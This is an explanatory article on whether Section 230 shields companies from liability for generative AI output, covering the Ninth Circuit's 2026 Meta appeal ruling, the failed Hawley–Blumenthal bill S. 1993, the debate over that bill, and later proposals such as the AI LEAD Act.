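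No US appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, written after a 2026 German ruling against Google, says no US court has resolved the issue for defamatory statements created by a search company's own AI. The closest decision is probably *Bouck v. Meta*, but that case was about AI tools for advertisers.

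### A defense, but not immunity from suit

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made it harder for companies to appeal early when a trial judge rejects a Section 230 defense. State attorneys general, school districts and individual users had sued Meta and other social media companies over harm to young people. The trial judge narrowed their claims under Section 230 but did not dismiss them all, and Meta appealed before trial.

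Defendants in federal court usually have to wait for a final judgment before they can appeal. EFF, a digital rights group, explains that one exception, the collateral order doctrine, allows an immediate appeal when the trial itself would endanger a substantial public interest. An immunity from suit can qualify because it is meant to spare the defendant a trial, but a defense to liability does not, because the defendant can still win on appeal after the trial.

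In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges wrote that Section 230 "merely provides a defense to liability—not immunity from suit," and that they therefore had no jurisdiction over Meta's appeal, according to the text published by FindLaw. The privacy group EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether the trial judge had applied Section 230 correctly.

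Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026), objects that the same court had often called Section 230 an "immunity from suit." The judges admitted that the court had used the phrase "somewhat loosely," but said this usage was not binding because the court had never decided whether a company could appeal immediately. Masnick argues that the law is valuable mainly as the kind of procedural shortcut Marchese described. Trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset under Section 230, but if a judge wrongly refuses, the company may have to go through a whole trial before it can appeal on that ground.

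This could matter a lot for a distinction like Kazaryan's, which depends on facts about each answer. If a complaint plausibly alleges that a chatbot invented an accusation, the judge will usually have to assume at first that it did. Even if the company's records show that the chatbot copied the accusation from a website, the company might not be able to use them until after the motion to dismiss. A company with a good Section 230 defense could therefore still face months of costly litigation in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, where OpenAI, Google and Meta have their headquarters.

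## The Hawley–Blumenthal bill compared with a case-by-case approach

Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects generative AI output. On June 14, 2023, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to settle the question by statute. The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993), which never became law, would have removed most of Section 230's protection from generative AI, whether an answer was copied or new.

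### What the bill would have removed

The U.S. Senate's *S. 1993* (2023) would add an exception to Section 230 for any civil claim or criminal charge against a provider if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence by the interactive computer service." It defines generative AI as a system "capable of generating novel text, video, images, audio, and other media" from prompts or other data that a person provides.

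Companies would lose § 230(c)(1) for these claims, the 26-word sentence they rely on in most Section 230 cases. They would keep only § 230(c)(2)(A), which protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. The exception also covers state law, which Section 230 now overrides when the two conflict, so state prosecutors could gain a lot. Federal prosecutors would gain little because Section 230 already doesn't limit federal criminal law.

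The bill doesn't create a right to sue, so a plaintiff would still need a claim under some other law, such as defamation. The company could still raise a First Amendment defense.

The definition depends on what a system can do, not on what it did in the case at hand. "Use or provision" is also broad, since it covers both companies that offer a chatbot to the public and companies that run a model behind the scenes. The law firm Proskauer thought the bill could extend to any online service with generative AI built in, but suspected that the drafters hadn't intended this, because they referred to "AI companies" in their press release.

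### What it would have changed

If a chatbot falsely says a builder was convicted of fraud, then on Kazaryan's view Section 230 probably already doesn't protect the company for that answer. The bill would mostly make that certain. The builder would no longer have to argue about who created the accusation, but he would still have to prove defamation.

The bill would make more difference in the case of the user who names five websites and gets a paragraph copied from each. Any modern chatbot can generate novel text, so the company would lose protection even though its chatbot only copied text here. A simple search tool that can only quote would keep its protection for the same paragraph. A judge could apply that rule easily, but it is hard to justify because the builder suffers the same harm from the same words either way.

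A social network's protection would depend largely on whose AI was involved. If a user made a fake image with another company's tool and uploaded it to Facebook, Meta would probably stay protected for hosting it because Meta didn't provide the AI. If the user made the image with Meta's own generator, Meta would probably lose protection.

Opponents pointed out a practical problem with this in a December 2023 letter to Senate leaders, organized by TechFreedom (R Street Institute, *S. 1993 Coalition Letter*, 2023). A network can't reliably tell whether an image came from its own tool, since users can save an image and post it later.

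The bill would treat AI editing very differently from current law. Suppose a network's AI corrects the spelling in a user's false post about the builder. Under Roommates.com, the network would keep its protection because the correction has nothing to do with the falsehood. S. 1993 doesn't require any connection between the AI's contribution and the falsehood. The coalition gave the example of a musician who writes libelous lyrics and uses an AI tool only to synthesize the singing. Under the bill, the company that made the tool could lose its protection.

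The coalition also claimed that a platform could face liability for all its users' posts simply because it offered predictive text. This seems exaggerated, since it's not obvious that publishing a post "involves" generative AI if the user typed it without the tool. A more convincing objection is that a plaintiff could get past an early motion to dismiss by plausibly alleging that AI was involved somehow, and the platform would then have to pay for a longer case.

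### No known response from Kazaryan

Kazaryan is not known to have commented publicly on S. 1993. She did not sign the coalition's letter, whose only individual signatory was Joshua Levine of the American Action Forum. She once worked for TechFreedom but left three years before it organized the letter.

TechFreedom's *Eliminating Section 230 for AI Puts All User Generated Content at Risk* lists 13 organizations behind the letter, including the ACLU, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Neither The Future of Free Speech nor Stand Together is on the list, so it would be wrong to treat the letter as Kazaryan's position or that of either organization.

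Kazaryan spoke at a 2026 Cato Institute conference, but the warning there against a blanket rule came from Miers. According to Andre Hiroki, who reported on the conference, Miers thought such a rule could affect how services rank, sort and edit other people's content, while Kazaryan discussed how the Supreme Court had gradually narrowed Section 230.

Any comparison between Kazaryan's view and the bill is therefore an inference. Under both, a company should expect no Section 230 protection for a new answer. They differ on copied answers, because her reasoning depends on what the chatbot did with the websites' text, which would be irrelevant under S. 1993.

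Kazaryan was describing current law, though, and someone could think that Section 230 arguably covers copied answers today and still want Congress to end that protection. Her general defense of the statute makes it unlikely that she wants this. In her Techdirt article on Senator Paul, she wrote that "we cannot and should not dismantle the legal foundation of online speech." But she was writing about a user's video, and she might accept a narrower exception for what a company's own model makes up.

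The coalition did mention a position like hers. The signatories wrote that some people believe Section 230 protects AI output, others believe it doesn't, and "still others" think it depends on the context, but they did not name anyone in the last group. They used the disagreement to argue that Congress should not cut the debate short.

### The arguments for and against

The sponsors wanted to make the law clear and give injured people a remedy. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023), gave the example of deepfakes, realistic fake images that can ruin the lives of the people they depict. Hawley said that "victims deserve their day in court." In *Sorry Sydney*, the advocacy group Public Knowledge made the related economic argument that if the law shielded language models, the public would bear the costs of a barely tested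 technology while tech companies received the benefits.

In *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*, published in Above the Law, Mike Masnick asked why the senators needed a bill if Section 230 didn't cover AI. He suggested that by writing one, they had implicitly accepted the argument Miers was then making that Section 230 does protect it.

Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told the Senate Commerce Committee on March 18, 2026, that Section 230 plainly does not protect a company from liability for the output of a model it has trained and deployed (*Testimony of Brad R. Carson*, 2026). But he wanted Congress to say so before a court ruled otherwise.

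Carson based his warning on *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), in which the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 protected a service even after it was notified of a harmful post. Under older law, distributors such as bookstores could be liable once they knew what they were distributing. Later courts built on *Zeran*, and he thinks the result has been nearly impossible to correct.

This is a persuasive argument for a clear statute, but not necessarily for S. 1993. Congress could declare that a company is an information content provider for whatever its model creates. That would settle the case of the invented conviction without affecting the spelling correction. Carson accepted that Section 230 may still protect a platform that hosts users' AI-made posts, but S. 1993 would not reliably preserve that protection if the platform supplied the AI tool.

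Masnick objects that the bill would take early dismissal away from companies. If someone sued Google over an automated search summary, he thought, Google would probably still win because it didn't know the summary was false, but perhaps only after discovery or a trial. A supporter of the bill could reply that early dismissal leaves the person whose reputation the summary damaged without compensation for that harm.

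The R Street Institute was worried about users who deliberately misuse a chatbot. In *Without Section 230 Protections, Generative AI Innovation Will Be Decimated*, it described asking ChatGPT to invent a reason why the actor Tony Danza dislikes puppies. ChatGPT supplied one and labeled it fiction. A user could remove the label and publish the rest as fact, and OpenAI might then face a lawsuit along with the user.

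The example is a fair objection to removing Section 230 protection regardless of who caused the harm. But R Street's prediction that AI companies "could not operate at all" was too strong. OpenAI could still argue that it never published the edited version. Chatbot companies have grown enormously since the prediction, without an appeals court ruling that Section 230 protects their output.

The coalition's argument about content moderation is harder to answer. Courts dismiss most lawsuits over moderation decisions under § 230(c)(1), usually early. If a network used generative AI to flag posts, S. 1993 would leave it with § 230(c)(2)(A), which requires it to show good faith. Good faith depends on facts, so the network might have to hand over internal documents before a judge could dismiss the case. The coalition noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4 to help revise its content policies, and that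 OpenAI might lose the § 230(c)(1) defense for this alone.

The bill's supporters could say the bill keeps the provision Congress wrote for moderators, which Carson called a "very reasonable" correction of the Prodigy ruling. Platforms would also still have a First Amendment defense for many of these decisions after *Moody*. But neither defense is as quick as § 230(c)(1), so the bill would give platforms a reason to avoid AI moderation tools even where those tools work better than human reviewers.

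State law was also in dispute. The coalition cited a 2023 Texas bill that would have made it a crime to provide information on how to obtain abortion drugs. Section 230 would have prevented Texas from enforcing such a law against a website over its users' posts, but S. 1993 could have allowed enforcement if the website's AI was involved. However, defamation and most personal injury claims also arise under state law, so the bill would have done little for the people it was meant to help if it had excluded state law.

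### The attempt to pass it, and later bills

The coalition sent its letter on December 11, 2023, because Hawley was planning to "hotline" the bill, which means checking whether any senator would object to passing it without a vote. Two days later he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected. A single objection defeats such a request, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley's attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023).

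Cruz was the only senator to object, and he said he agreed with Hawley's sentiment, according to Communications Daily's *Davidson Wants NTIA to Focus on Pragmatic, Law-Based AI Solutions* (2023). His objection therefore shows little about whether he thought Section 230 should protect chatbots. Techdirt's *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill* welcomed the outcome and credited him with a few good points, but dismissed most of his reasoning as misleading. Hawley told the Senate that the bill "just says that these huge companies can be liable like any other company," according to his office's *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable* (2023).

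GovInfo's official record (2023) lists Blumenthal as the only cosponsor and shows no committee action after the bill's referral to the Commerce Committee. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Hawley returned to AI liability in September 2025 with Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken express warranties or unreasonably dangerous defects. Its definition of harm includes damage to reputation, so the builder might be able to sue under it. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's announcement, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car that injures a child.

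The AI LEAD Act never mentions Section 230, so a developer could presumably still invoke it. A judge would then have to decide, as in *Lemmon v. Snap*, whether the claim was really about design. Kazaryan's argument for protecting copied answers could therefore survive.

Carson urged Congress to pass legislation from Hawley and Durbin that "would make clear that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI," but he did not name it, and it is unclear which bill he meant. The AI LEAD Act is sponsored by Hawley and Durbin but does not do this. S. 1993 would have done it, but Durbin was not a sponsor and the bill had already expired. The AI LEAD Act went to the Judiciary Committee, and as of late August 2026, PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* still listed it only as introduced.

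Some senators now want to end Section 230 for everyone. In December 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a bill that would let the law expire unless Congress renewed it. Hawley and Blumenthal are cosponsors, according to Durbin's office (2025). Medill reported that the bill had not reached the Senate floor by spring 2026. A House bill from Representative Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, would end Section 230 at the end of December 2026. It also went to committee, according to California Insider's *Lawmakers, Parents Push to Make Suing Tech Firms Easier*.

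A Senate discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would also change Section 230. It would require AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
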